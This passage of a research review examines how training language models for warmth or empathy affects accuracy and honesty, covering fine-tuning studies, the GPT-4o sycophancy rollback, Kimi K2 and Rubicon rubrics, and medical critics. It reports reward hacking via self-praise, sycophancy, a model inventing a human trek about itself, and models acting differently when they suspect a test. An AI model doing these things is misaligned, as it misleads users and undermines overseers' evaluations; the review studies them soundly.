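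GPT-4o is the weakest of the three cases. An earlier version of the same work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), compared only Qwen and Llama. It reported significant differences in about 90% of conditions, so adding GPT-4o seems to have lowered the figure. The researchers also trained the cold GPT-4o at less than half the learning rate of the warm one, because its training was unstable at higher rates. A lower learning rate changes a model less, which would make the cold version look safer even if style had no effect.

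The comparison has another limit, which applies to all three models. Suppose that fine-tuning on these conversations raises the error rate by f whatever the style, that warm writing adds w, and that cold writing adds c. Then

warm − cold = (f + w) − (f + c) = w − c

This removes f, but the remaining difference equals the accuracy lost to warmth only if c is zero. A terse, direct style may make a model more accurate, as it seems to have done for Llama 70B. In that case c is negative and the comparison overstates the loss from warmth. To measure w alone, researchers need another version of the model, trained on the original answers.

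### The neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained that version in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the conversation set at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and used three models of about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3. They trained one copy of each model on the original answers, one on warm rewrites, and one on "adaptive" rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. The table shows how far the neutral and warm copies moved from the starting model, in percentage points.

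| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen3, neutral | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Training on the original answers hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes much more. The warm copies of Llama and Qwen3 did noticeably worse only on TriviaQA, by 4 points each, and the warm DeepSeek did 9 points better there. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training data, because long, casual conversations pull a model away from the short factual questions in the tests. In the notation above, f is large and w is close to zero.

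Llama's 14-point loss on GSM8K may be weak evidence about its mathematical ability. The original model scored only 39%, and Shi and colleagues raised that to 65% by changing only the prompt, so the score depends heavily on how the model sets out its work. The losses on TruthfulQA are better evidence for their argument.

Even so, f may not have been large in the first study. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did, even counting both of the first study's passes through its data, and used twice the learning rate of the first study's open models. The first study's cold models also trained on the same conversations as the warm ones, with little or no loss. If those conversations had done serious damage, the cold style would have had to cancel it almost exactly in both Qwen and GPT-4o, which is possible but unlikely.

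The neutral control is also flawed, because its answers were ChatGPT's originals while the warm ones had been rewritten by a language model. The rewriting may have improved the answers as well as making them warmer. Neutral rewrites by the same model would have been a stricter control.

The two studies have only one model in common, the small Llama. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it, and it was the only one of their models to lose general knowledge. Both findings may therefore be right. Heavy fine-tuning could damage small models whatever the tone, while larger models could lose some accuracy from warm fine-tuning but not from cold fine-tuning. Training Qwen 32B and Llama 70B on the 1,617 conversations with their original answers would test this with little compute.

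### Honesty after task-aligned training

Shi and colleagues next tried to remove the mismatch between training and tests by drawing 4,803 examples from ten datasets that resemble the tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout. The other, adaptive set was direct on mathematics, firm when a user was mistaken, professional on medicine and safety, and warm in emotional support. This time the warm models kept their knowledge, and none lost more than 2 points on TruthfulQA or MedQA.

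The models did become less honest on MASK, the benchmark from which the first study took its disinformation requests. MASK pressures a model to assert something false, for example by requesting an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Separate prompts elicit the model's belief, and an answer given under pressure counts as dishonest if it contradicts that belief.

| Model | Original | Warm | Adaptive |
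|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Data shift is a less convincing explanation here, although none of the ten datasets consisted of requests like those in MASK. With only 125 requests, two scores near 50% could differ by about 12 points by chance, so the loss is clear for Llama, borderline for DeepSeek and uncertain for Qwen3. Shi and colleagues' claim that warmth is not the root cause is too strong for these results, because honesty fell in the experiment designed to remove the shift.

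Each warm model also did worse than its adaptive counterpart, but this experiment had no neutral version, so the results don't show that a warm tone is worse than a neutral one. In the larger experiment, the adaptive models also beat the warm ones on MASK, by 28, 3 and 15 points, but the warm models beat the *neutral* ones by 8, 2 and 15. The adaptive answers may have raised honesty because they included examples of correcting people firmly. The task-aligned results are still a reason not to use a warm tone for everything.

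### Warm prompts and emotional questions

A prompt can change a model's tone without training, so a shift in training data can't explain the prompt's effects. When Ibrahim and colleagues prompted models to be warm, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. But when the question included a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B.

When Shi and colleagues gave the small Llama the same kind of warm prompt, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 58% and its score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. GPT-4o mini's mathematics score fell with each warmer prompt, from 91.5% to 84.6%, while its honesty score on MASK rose from 12% to 44%. Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth reduces accuracy, but their results include some of the better evidence that it can, as well as evidence that the effect depends on the model and the task.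 *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found similar variation when it gave 13 open models agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeableness strongly increased sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in some other models it had no effect or reduced it.

Developers can avoid some of the loss. A prompt that put accuracy first and allowed warmth where appropriate raised GPT-4o mini's TruthfulQA score from 82.0% to 85.3%. It also raised the empathy rating of its counselling answers from 3.67 to 3.79 out of 5, although its mathematics score fell by about 3 points.

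To test emotional questions more widely, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EMOFACT. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 ordinary test questions, producing 13,312 variants. They tested the original, warm and adaptive versions of Llama and DeepSeek from the task-aligned experiment. Medical reasoning scores fell in five of the six models. The original Llama fell furthest, from 43% to 29%, and sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama fell only from 53% to 49%.

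On medical reasoning, emotion did not hurt the warm models more than the originals, contrary to what Ibrahim and colleagues' results would suggest. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because the warm models here had been trained on medical reasoning and the figures average over four emotions, whereas sadness stood out in theirs. Emotional sentences made all six models more honest on MASK.

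### Measuring tone and claims separately

These disputes depend partly on how researchers measure warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used SocioT Warmth, which uses an old language model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues collected human ratings of paired answers and found that SocioT matched people's view of which answer was more empathetic in only 31% of comparisons. GPT-4o matched it in 78% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%. Four small evaluators that Shi and colleagues trained on about 45,000 texts matched it in 70% to 78%. SocioT's low score doesn't undermine the first study much, because warmth and empathy are not quite the same, and human raters also confirmed that the study's models came across as warmer.

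A bigger gap in both studies is that they mostly score an answer's correctness without recording how its tone changed. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) scored both. They gave a language model a summary of statistical results and one of four instructions: describe the results neutrally, be honest, be brutally critical, or search hard for anything significant. They ran each instruction 30 times on each of four summaries, for 480 reports. A judge model, given the correct interpretation, recorded whether each report's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was more positive or negative than a plain restatement. The table shows four of the sixteen combinations.

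| What the data showed | Instruction | Wrong conclusion | Shifted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | Be critical | 97% | 100% |
| An apparent effect explained by a confound | Be critical | 0% | 83% |
| No effect, with a large sample | Seek significance | 0% | 90% |
| No clear effect, with a small sample | Seek significance | 100% | 97% |

The tone shifted in all four rows, but the conclusion went wrong only in the first and last, so a critic that judged only tone would treat all four as equally bad. Balani and Panda write that a confound blocks both kinds of shift almost entirely, but the 83% contradicts that for tone. The errors in the last row were not flattery. Most of those reports admitted that there was no positive finding, but wrongly treated the study as good evidence of no effect when the sample was too small to tell.

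The experiment's instructions asked for harshness or enthusiasm, not warmth, and 30 runs on one summary are weak evidence about other data. Balani and Panda also defined the tone measure for reports with a correct conclusion, but the judge applied it to nearly every report in the first and last rows. Still, applying the same two scores to Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models would separate answers that state an unwelcome fact gently from answers that get the fact wrong.

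### Empathy as a reward

In the fine-tuning experiments, models imitated answers that had already been made warm. A model trained with an AI critic that rewards empathy instead learns by trial and error which replies score well. Shi and colleagues tried this in a single run with Qwen2.5 7B and GRPO, the method used in the rubric experiments. A judge model scored replies to emotional messages on how well they showed understanding of the user's feelings, expressed care and met the user's unspoken need. A smaller part of the reward covered general quality, including accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

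| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling answers (out of 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MASK honesty | 26% | 20% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 87% | 87% |

Scores on TriviaQA and MASK fell, as Ibrahim and colleagues would predict. But this is weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a different reward, and a 6-point change on MASK could easily be due to chance. TriviaQA also required an exact match, so a correct answer in unexpected wording counted as wrong.

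*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user as the critic. DeepSeek-V3 played a person with a background, a problem and a hidden intention, and after each reply it updated a score from 0 to 100 for that person's mood. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the conversation. The best trained version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 79.2 on a test of emotional support, up from 13.3 before training. Its scores barely changed on mathematics (77.8 to 76.6), code (26.7 to 28.0) and following instructions (70.4 to 68.6).

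Training against this critic changed tone far more than the other skills tested. Part of the gain comes from the test, in which DeepSeek-V3 again played the users. The capability results are also less reassuring than they look, because none measured factual accuracy or sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had also kept their mathematics scores.

The policy's replies contained much more praise and empathy as training went on, while advice stayed rare. The researchers see this as a move away from shallow solutions, and a separate judge rated the trained models' suggestions as better than the original model's. But when they used a more guarded simulated user, a version of the policy that reasoned before replying still improved at empathy while its suggestions got worse. The researchers think most of those conversations never reached the point where advice was appropriate, so training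 had little good advice to reinforce.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 32-billion-parameter companion model for empathy and for sounding human. One of their human-likeness judges was given a single reply without the conversation, and it distinguished human replies from machine-written ones with 91% accuracy. When they trained the model against this judge, it learned to write natural-sounding replies without regard to logical consistency. A replacement judge that was also given the conversation produced a better balance, but it was slightly less accurate on ordinary test replies (89%) and far less accurate on a set of hard cases (31%, against 91% for the first judge). Anyone choosing between the judges by their accuracy on finished replies would have picked the one that failed in training.

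A critic's design can similarly affect flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces pressure towards sycophancy during training to how developers specify the judge's rubric.

The companion model also lost some competence, but the reward for empathy was probably not the cause. On a private test of memory for the conversation, consistency and common sense, its score fell from 45.5% to 29.1% during supervised fine-tuning, before the reward was introduced. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 34.5%. The published scores all fit a test of 55 questions, so the gain may be three more correct answers. Zhang and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, which contained far more role-play than companionship. Shi and colleagues explain the damage in their own models similarly.

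## Tone as a side effect and as a target in released models

Companies also change the tone of the models they release through training, sometimes unintentionally. In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more flattering. That year, the Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote rules against flattery into the training of Kimi K2, and a team at Ant Group trained a model to sound more human. The developers describe these rewards in more detail than an outsider could, but their accounts include few of the control groups that the research experiments had.

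### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, so that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

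Tone was one of the update's targets. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, explains that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, and attributes the resulting sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the later account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

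Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 off an answer's score for a flattering sentence, and the users' signal adds 0.5. If the users' signal has a share w of the total weight, the sentence changes the reward by

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3

At w = 0.2, the sentence lowers the reward by 0.14, so training discourages it. Raising w to 0.4 makes the same sentence increase the reward by 0.02, so training starts to encourage it. Two changes that each shifted 0.2 of the weight would therefore pass when tested separately but fail when combined.

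In this account, the preference for flattery came from users, not from an AI critic. ChatGPT users don't see the answers a model writes during training, so OpenAI presumably had a model predict their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that model would only have reproduced what users liked. OpenAI doesn't describe the main signal, which may have included AI judgments. If so, they helped limit the flattery. The episode is therefore not evidence that AI critics favour tone, though it is evidence that a modest change to the rewards can alter a model's manner before its developer notices. Neither account gives accuracy scores for the withdrawn version, so the effect on competence is unknown.

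*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who took this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. However, OpenAI's first account describes such feedback as an ordinary part of its training. The new part may have been how the data entered the reward.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. It ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the measures in that trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users responded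 positively.

Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds to block a release, even when the trial results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and let users choose from several default personalities.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, is a better test of AI feedback because the model judges its own answers. The K2 announcement distinguishes tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming, from tasks without them, such as writing a research report. A program can reward correct answers to the checkable tasks. For the rest, K2 writes several answers to a request, then acts as critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot first prepared it for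 this role with public and in-house preference data.

| Rubric | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | A concise answer, with one definite choice if the user wants one |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | Natural dialogue in a tone that suits the context, such as empathetic, formal or casual |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Attention to the request, without remarks about the question or unwarranted flattery |
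| Initial praise | No compliments to the user or the question at the start |
| Explicit justification | No explanation of why the answer is good |

The last two are prohibitions, which Moonshot added to prevent reward hacking. Human annotators also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

None of the five rubrics in the table mentions factual accuracy. Moonshot checks part of that separately, using a judge model to find factual claims that the material given to K2 doesn't support. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, the critic may weigh it against its existing preferences. The rubrics therefore specify what kind of tone the critic should prefer, but not how much tone should count.

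To keep the critic accurate, Moonshot continually updates it using K2's latest answers to problems with known results. If the critic prefers a fluent wrong solution to a clumsy correct one, the known result can expose the mistake. The critic can also adapt as K2's writing changes, which a fixed reward model can't do. This training addresses a weakness in reward models, since those that Liu and colleagues tested were often close to guessing on mathematics and code. Moonshot expects the benefit to carry over to subjective judgments. It may do so for a history essay, where care in checking claims would help, but a critic can't learn from mathematics problems how much sympathy a grieving user needs.

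Moonshot warns that these rules may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain. One reason is the preference for a single definite answer. Another, according to Moonshot, is that the prohibitions rule out disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", although their published wording covers only praise and self-justification. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive answers, so a rule that removes flattery could encourage an assertive tone that makes mistakes harder to notice.

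Moonshot's published results don't settle whether this happened. K2 correctly answered 31.0% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. To detect overconfidence, a reader would need to know how many of the other 69% K2 answered incorrectly instead of declining to answer.

Even with the ban on opening compliments, K2 ranked fifth on Arena's leaderboard in mid-July 2025, and first among open models, after more than 3,000 votes. Arena's voters saw only the finished model, so it is unclear whether the ban raised or lowered its rank.

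### Rubicon and the human voice

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove the preachy, formulaic voice that people associate with AI. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open 30-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 examples created with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, and called the result Rubicon-preview.

Under one rubric, for a style called "Plain Narrative", the critic looks for calm acceptance, concrete details, restrained emotion and short, simple sentences, and scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5 each. The critic must put stylistic authenticity above "literary polish or technical correctness" and treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. A critic that follows this rubric will favour tone over correctness by design, which is reasonable for a short story.

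Such a style can lead a model to make false claims about itself. Huang and colleagues show how two models answered the question "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original Qwen model said that it has no personal experiences and asked about the user's. Rubicon-preview described the third day of its solo trek through the Swiss Alps, though the user had not asked for fiction. Huang and colleagues present this answer as an example of greater human-likeness. It is more human-like, but training removed the true statement. A critic looking for artificiality would mark down a statement that begins "I don't experience emotions."

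The story isn't very plain either. It includes the phrase "a symphony of ache", and the mountain becomes "a companion in the act of becoming". The rubric asked for restraint, so either the critic accepted ornate writing as authentic or the training didn't get far enough to remove it.

Early training runs also provide some evidence that AI critics reward flattery. Reward hacking began quickly, and Huang and colleagues examined the answers with unusually high rewards, identified the recurring tricks, and wrote a filter to catch them. The filter reduces the reward to zero if an answer opens by praising the user's question or contains passages that praise the answer itself. Moonshot's rules forbid the same two habits, and developers would have little need to ban them if they had not raised rewards. But Huang and colleagues don't report how common the habits were or how much they added to the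 score.

The filter checks only whether the first sentence praises the question. An answer that opens with "This is a great question" receives no reward, but one that praises the question in its second sentence passes. An answer that agrees with a user's false belief also passes, although this form of sycophancy is more harmful.

### Reasoning scores and conflicting tasks

Huang and colleagues report that the training preserved the model's general abilities. The scores are more mixed than that:

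| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench3) | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| Creative writing (Creative Writing V3) | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.50 | 81.67 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.00 | 70.83 |
| Mathematics (Math500) | 94.75 | 94.55 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 63.00 | 60.35 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 63.77 | 59.43 |
| Average of the five reasoning tests | 73.80 | 73.37 |

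The average of the reasoning tests hardly changed because a gain in mathematics offset losses in science and programming. The paper's discussion mentions only the gains. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a rise of 4.17 points amounts to a little over one problem, while the drop on GPQA-Diamond is about five of its 198 questions. All of these changes could be noise, and the paper gives no measure of uncertainty. The safest reading is that training for style did no large damage to reasoning and may have done a little. None of these tests would have lowered a model's score for inventing the trek, since none measures whether a model tells the truth about itself.

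The gains in tone have a similar weakness, because language models grade both EQ-Bench3 and the creative writing test. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings at scale. They say the benchmarks did not consistently reflect what people thought, but they don't publish the ratings.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from two separate training runs by Huang and colleagues. Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy made the model worse at following strict instructions, lowering its scores by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie. Training only on instruction following lowered its emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. They call this the "seesaw effect". It resembles the loss of accuracy in models trained to be warm, but empathy may not be the cause here, because the first run also trained creativity, which could by itself make a model less likely to keep to a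 word limit.

Huang and colleagues addressed this by training in stages, though they don't claim that it is a definitive solution. The model first learned to follow instructions, with rewards that a program could often check, and then moved on to creative and emotional tasks. The final model lost only 1.9 points on IFEval and gained 4.5 on Collie. They say that mixing both kinds of task in one run often lowered overall performance, but they publish no scores for a mixed run, so readers can't tell how much the order of the stages mattered.

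They also describe ways of combining rubric scores that could limit how far tone can make up for weak substance. A veto cancels the reward from all other criteria when a response fails a critical one, and saturation reduces the reward for each further improvement on a criterion. In the invented case at the start of the report, a policy gained more from five points of tone (1.0) than from one point of competence (0.8). If tone added no reward after the second point, the five points would add only 0.4, and training would improve competence first.

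### How developers measure tone now

Since the GPT-4o episode, developers have mostly published figures on sycophancy. Wizwand's benchmark listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* reports that GPT-4o scored 14.5 on an offline test of how common sycophancy is, compared with 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the reasoning version. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists falls in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early trials with real users.

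In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations with users who may be delusional or manic. Language models grade the answers, according to *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* notes that the tests use cases earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The tests check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies, so a model could pass them all while being much warmer or much colder than its users need.

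For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic tested sycophancy with a fixed set of prompts and, separately, with an automated auditor. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, according to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). By April 2026, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview scored warmth as its own measure, as the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit* shows.

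Measuring sycophancy alone would be risky, because a developer could lower the score by making a model cold. When Anthropic reported on Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it also covered the opposite fault, "wet blanket" responses that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These had become slightly more common than in Sonnet 4.6, while sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts) had improved markedly. Training against flattery may have gone a little too far, but Sonnet 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6 in many other ways that could also explain the increase.

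Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes how the audit works. An investigator model draws on about 2,100 written scenarios and runs about 4,100 sessions with the model under test. It can play the user, write the system prompt and supply tool results. A separate judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen qualities. It scores nearly every quality in every session, including many where the quality could hardly arise, so the scores mean little on their own and are useful mainly for comparing models.

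These scores themselves come from an AI critic. If the judge favors a certain kind of warmth, models that show it will score higher than they should. A judge that rates dozens of qualities in one transcript is also susceptible to the halo effects that Sunkavalli measured in essay marks. Human ratings of a sample of the same transcripts would show how far to trust the scores for tone.

The same system card reports honesty and accuracy, using tests separate from the audit. Under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert something false when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. K2's SimpleQA score lacks this breakdown. But measuring both tone and competence in a finished model doesn't establish whether training for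 one affected the other. That would require a comparison model trained without the reward for tone, or in Moonshot's case without the ban on opening praise, and a second full training run would be expensive.

Audit scores are also harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers looked at the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during its audit. In 43% of transcripts they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that flatters less when it suspects a test would look less sycophantic in the audit than it is with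 users. Measuring sycophancy in live conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, largely avoids this problem.

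## AI feedback that improved task performance

In August 2026, Google researchers reported training a medical model against an AI critic. They had physicians compare its consultations with the original model's without knowing which model had produced them. The physicians saw a large improvement in history taking and treatment plans and a small one in empathy. This is the strongest evidence that training on AI feedback need not favour tone, though this kind of comparison is missing for the released models. Other work on models and students also found gains in substance, but it rarely shows which feature of the feedback produced them.

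### A reward weighted towards medicine

In *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash practised on about 57,000 simulated cases. In each case, it interviewed a patient played by another copy of the same model, then submitted a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes. Some patients had instructions to withhold a decisive fact. For example, one woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks which one. The pill, lisinopril, is causing the swelling, so a doctor who doesn't ask could easily miss the diagnosis.

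A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the consultation with the true diagnosis in front of it. Each part of the score ran from 0 to 1:

reward = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 history + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

The three communication items were building a relationship, gathering information and responding to emotions. If they counted equally, the best possible response to a patient's emotions scored 0.11 points more than the worst (3 × 1/9 × 1/3). Inventing clinical information lowered the score by 2 points. Recommending something dangerous for that patient lowered it by 3, enough to cancel a perfect score on everything else.

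The judge marked each group of criteria in a separate call, as in the essay experiments, but here each call received only the material it needed. The call that marked the diagnosis received the submitted diagnosis and the case file but not the conversation, so kindness to the patient could not raise that mark.

### What the training changed

On 200 new cases of the same type, the average score for asking about the patient's social life and habits doubled, from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5. The score for overall management rose from 3.98 to 4.52, and the score for responding to emotions rose from 2.63 to 3.06. The share of cases with a good list of possible diagnoses barely changed (86.4% to 88.4%). On 200 harder cases, in which patients played down their symptoms or tried to mislead the doctor, the model missed warning signs in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5%.

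The same judge supplied the reward and produced these scores, so the scores mainly show that the model learned to produce output that the judge scores highly. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their automated marking is biased in favour of the trained model.

The physicians' ratings don't have that problem because the physicians compared the two versions on 97 clinician-designed cases, with both running in the same telehealth software.

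| Quality | Physicians preferred the trained model | Average preference (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | +1.42 |
| Overall impression | 87.6% | +1.21 |
| Appropriateness of the management plan | 75.3% | +0.93 |
| Diagnostic assessment | 66.0% | +0.89 |
| Naturalness | 47.4% | +0.56 |
| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | +0.53 |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | +0.33 |

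Most ratings were ties for both empathy (62%) and avoiding invented facts (77%). If the physicians had simply liked the trained model more overall, they would have favored it on these two measures as well, so a halo effect probably doesn't explain the table. The software may already have made both versions fairly empathetic, leaving less room for improvement in empathy. Even so, training against this critic changed substance more than tone, and the physicians saw no loss of competence.

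Tests with known diagnoses gave weaker results. In AgentClinic, where the model questions a simulated patient, it correctly diagnosed 184 of 215 cases based on exam questions, up from 175, and 120 of 200 cases based on hospital records, up from 107. Either gain could be due to chance. On another benchmark, CRAFT-MD, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.8% when the model had to interview the patient and name the disease itself, but fell from 94.2% to 93.7% when it read a complete description and picked from a list. This suggests the model got better at gathering information without gaining much medical knowledge.

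One result looks more like a preference for tone. On simulated patients who returned for several visits, communication improved by 8.5 percentage points and reasoning about management by 8.3, while a separate category for diagnosis and management rose by a statistically insignificant 0.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the marking here too. The two results don't contradict each other, because the communication questionnaire covered more than warmth and the cases differed from those the physicians saw. But the AI judge's scores showed a large gain in communication while physicians mostly saw no difference in empathy, which is a reason to trust the physicians more.

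In the invented case at the start of the report, training moved towards tone because tone was easier to improve. Here, history taking improved fastest, levelling off after the first 75 training steps. Communication improved slowly, perhaps because it carried so little weight. It was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might have shifted more towards tone.

The model also showed signs of being too thorough. The typical consultation grew from 18 turns to 23, and many reached 30 turns, where a penalty began. Oncologists who reviewed 100 cancer cases liked the fuller histories but noticed that the model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a frightened patient.

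### AMIE and its critic

AMIE, an earlier medical system from Google, learned from written criticism instead of scores. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, had AMIE play the doctor, the patient, a moderator and the critic. Redgate and colleagues later borrowed parts of this design, but AMIE's critic had an advantage that theirs lacked, because it knew the correct diagnosis. It judged the doctor on four criteria:

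- The doctor is empathetic, professional and concise.
- The doctor asks no more than one or two questions at a time and doesn't repeat them.
- The replies are accurate, flow naturally and don't reveal that the doctor is an AI.
- The doctor asks enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses, then narrows them down to the right one and offers treatment.

After each critique, the doctor started again with the same patient and could still see the earlier conversation. The researchers did this twice, fine-tuned AMIE on the revised conversations, and repeated the process with the improved model. Each cycle produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, adds that they discarded conversations in which AMIE failed to reach an accurate diagnosis.

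The preprint reprints one critique, of a consultation with a woman whose hand had gone numb. The first of its five suggestions was to reassure her early on, with a sample sentence. The other four were clinical, such as asking which fingers were weak and whether moving her neck made the symptoms worse. In the next conversation, the doctor used the sample sentence almost word for word and also asked the clinical questions. So this critique addressed substance as well as tone, and the doctor could act on it. But as Tu and colleagues note, it missed the most important point, that the doctor should mainly have advised her to see a physician in person. One example also can't show what the critic usually wrote.

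For the journal version, the researchers compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played 159 patients, and each consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat without being told which was which. Three specialists assessed each consultation. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first more often than the physicians did (p = 0.0017), and it was also more accurate however many of the listed diagnoses were counted. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 qualities and the actors on 25 of 26, including empathy. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of AI and communication in healthcare, reports that in the preprint's slightly smaller trial, 30% of AMIE's consultations received the top rating for responding to emotions, compared with 5% of the physicians'.

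AMIE did better than the physicians on both diagnosis and manner. However, Tu and colleagues point out that AMIE's replies were much longer, which may have made it seem more caring. The physicians were also unused to consulting by text chat.

These results don't show what the critic contributed, because the researchers did not train a version of AMIE without it. AMIE had also trained on medical exam questions and 89,027 transcripts of real consultations, and it worked through a chain of reasoning before each reply. One analysis suggests that the critic had little to do with AMIE's lead in diagnosis. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when it read the physicians' conversations instead of its own, so its advantage seems to have come from interpreting the information, whereas the critic had mostly coached it in how to conduct the interview. That coaching may still have helped AMIE interview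 as well as the physicians did.

The only direct test of the critic compared 1,142 simulated conversations before and after a round of criticism. The revised conversations scored higher on all four criteria tested, which came from the parts of a British clinical examination that cover managing patients' concerns and looking after their welfare. AMIE did the scoring itself, but it agreed with a specialist about as well as a second specialist did, so its scores are somewhat reliable. The test showed that the critic improved the doctor's manner, but nobody tested whether it improved the diagnoses.

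### Rubrics, checklists and planted bugs

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues) compared training a model on rubric-based scores with training it on a judge's single overall score for each answer. The best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. HealthBench is also graded with rubrics, so some of that gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics without giving better answers. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, so a model can't raise its score through persuasive wording. This makes the 7% figure more trustworthy evidence of a gain in substance.

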